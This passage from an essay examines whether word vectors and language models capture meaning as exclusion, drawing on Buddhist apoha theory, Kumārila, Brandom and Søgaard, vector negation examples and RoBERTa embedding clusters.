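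| Word | Vector | Similarity to "cow" | Similarity to "cow NOT horse" |
|---|---|---|---|
| horse | (1, 0) | 0.80 | 0 |
| sheep | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.94 | 0.28 |
| butter | (0, 1) | 0.60 | 1.00 |

No cow is a horse, so "a cow that is not a horse" should mean the same as "a cow". But the vector operation removes everything that cows and horses share, including being farm animals, and the result points in the same direction as "butter". Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues risked the same error when they subtracted a false-positive direction from a concept's direction. The operation works worst for exact opposites. If $b=-a$, it returns zero, although the negation should change nothing, because a thing that has a property never has the opposite one.

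In this system "not $b$" on its own stands for all the vectors at right angles to $b$. Negating twice gives back the line through $b$, so "not non-cow" returns "cow". But constructing the non-cow vectors requires starting with the cow vector, as Kumārila would have expected. And most vectors lie neither on the line through "horse" nor at right angles to it. "Cow" has a similarity of 0.8 to "horse", so it counts as neither a horse nor a non-horse, whereas in logic a cow is a non-horse.

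### Near but incompatible

Real models show the same mismatch between similarity and exclusion. In *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, Grindrod and Grindrod (2025) examined RoBERTa, a transformer encoder from 2019 that gives each token a fixed vector before taking context into account. They sorted its 50,265 fixed vectors into 200 clusters and inspected them by hand. Many clusters contained only symbols or parts of words, but they list 67 that clearly group words with related meanings, such as body parts, countries and clothing.

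Some of these clusters contain words that exclude each other, such as "northern" and "southern", "smaller" and "bigger", and "Germany" and "Spain". "Vampire" is in a different cluster from "northern", though a vampire can be northern. In these cases, incompatible words are closer together than compatible ones. The pattern isn't uniform, since words of strong praise such as "fantastic" are in a separate cluster from "horrible" and "terrible".

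Distributional semantics predicts this. "Smaller" and "bigger" get similar vectors because phrases like "the smaller house" and "the bigger house" appear in much the same contexts. For the same reason, antonyms used as negatives share a dimension of content with the positives. In Dignāga's hierarchy, too, words that directly exclude each other fall under a common heading, as "tree" and "pot" do under "earthen thing". Similarity therefore helps find candidates for exclusion, but it doesn't distinguish synonyms from rivals.

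The clusters come from the fixed vectors alone, and later layers may represent incompatibility in some other way. Classifiers can be trained to recognise contradictions from a model's activations, so the information is often there or easy to compute. However, the distance between two vectors is not a reliable measure of whether the concepts are incompatible.

### How we learn a concept and what it means

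Much of the appeal of exclusion-based accounts comes from confusing a theory of how a learner acquires a concept with a theory of what makes a word mean what it does. Grindrod draws a related distinction between the evidence a theory of meaning uses and what the theory is about. Facts about how minds or machines process language may bear on a theory of the language itself.

A learner can work out the bank's 30-day limit for refunds from honoured requests alone, and that limit excludes day 31 just as firmly as if the bank had refused a request on that day. Another learner might reach the same limit through a single refusal. Both learners have the same concept despite learning it differently, so whether hard negatives help in training is not evidence for or against the claim that a concept's meaning consists in what it excludes.

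Within a fixed collection of things, a list of what a concept excludes gives the same information as a list of what it includes. Kumārila began from this point and argued, in the verse that Jha translates, that anyone who accepts "negation of the non-cow" as the meaning of "cow" has already accepted the universal "cow". Dharmakīrti would deny that any such universal exists, but training experiments can't settle that dispute because it is about what exists in the world.

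Søgaard distinguishes inferential semantics, which concerns the relations between pieces of text, from referential semantics, which connects words with things in the world. Saussure's values and Brandom's incompatibilities belong to inferential semantics. Søgaard thinks it odd to deny that language models have inferential semantics, given how well they judge entailment and synonymy. Whether they also refer to anything is more controversial, and he compares several answers.

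One view is that a model's vectors can refer to things because their structure matches the structure of those things. Another is that reference passes along chains of communication. A man is called James, whatever he is like, because someone gave him that name and other people picked it up, and a model trained on their texts may inherit the link. Some philosophers think only chatbots trained on human feedback can refer. Søgaard rejects that restriction and combines the first two views. He thinks a model's internal structure can fix the meaning of colour words, while names depend more on chains of communication.

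Names are hard to explain if meaning consists only in exclusion. "James" doesn't pick out a particular man by ruling out descriptions, and two people who disagree about almost everything he has done can still be talking about him. Colour words suit an exclusion-based account better, since a surface that is red all over can't also be green all over. But the pattern of exclusions might be the same if "red" and "green" swapped meanings, so something else has to connect each word with its colour.

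Grindrod asks whether a model implements a given theory of meaning, that is, whether its parts and processes correspond to those the theory describes. He assumes for the sake of argument that language models interpret the sentences they receive, but notes that a correspondence would be informative even without that assumption, because it would show one way language could work. He concludes that transformers combine a standing meaning for each word with adjustments for context, which fits neither side of the usual debate.

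Contrastive training pushes negatives away from an anchor, but this doesn't mean the encoder implements apoha or Brandom's semantics, since the finished encoder contains vectors and no record of what was pushed away. To show that a model implements either, researchers would have to find something in it that marks "circular" and "triangular" as incompatible but "red" and "square" as merely different, and then show that the model uses this distinction to infer what follows from a sentence.
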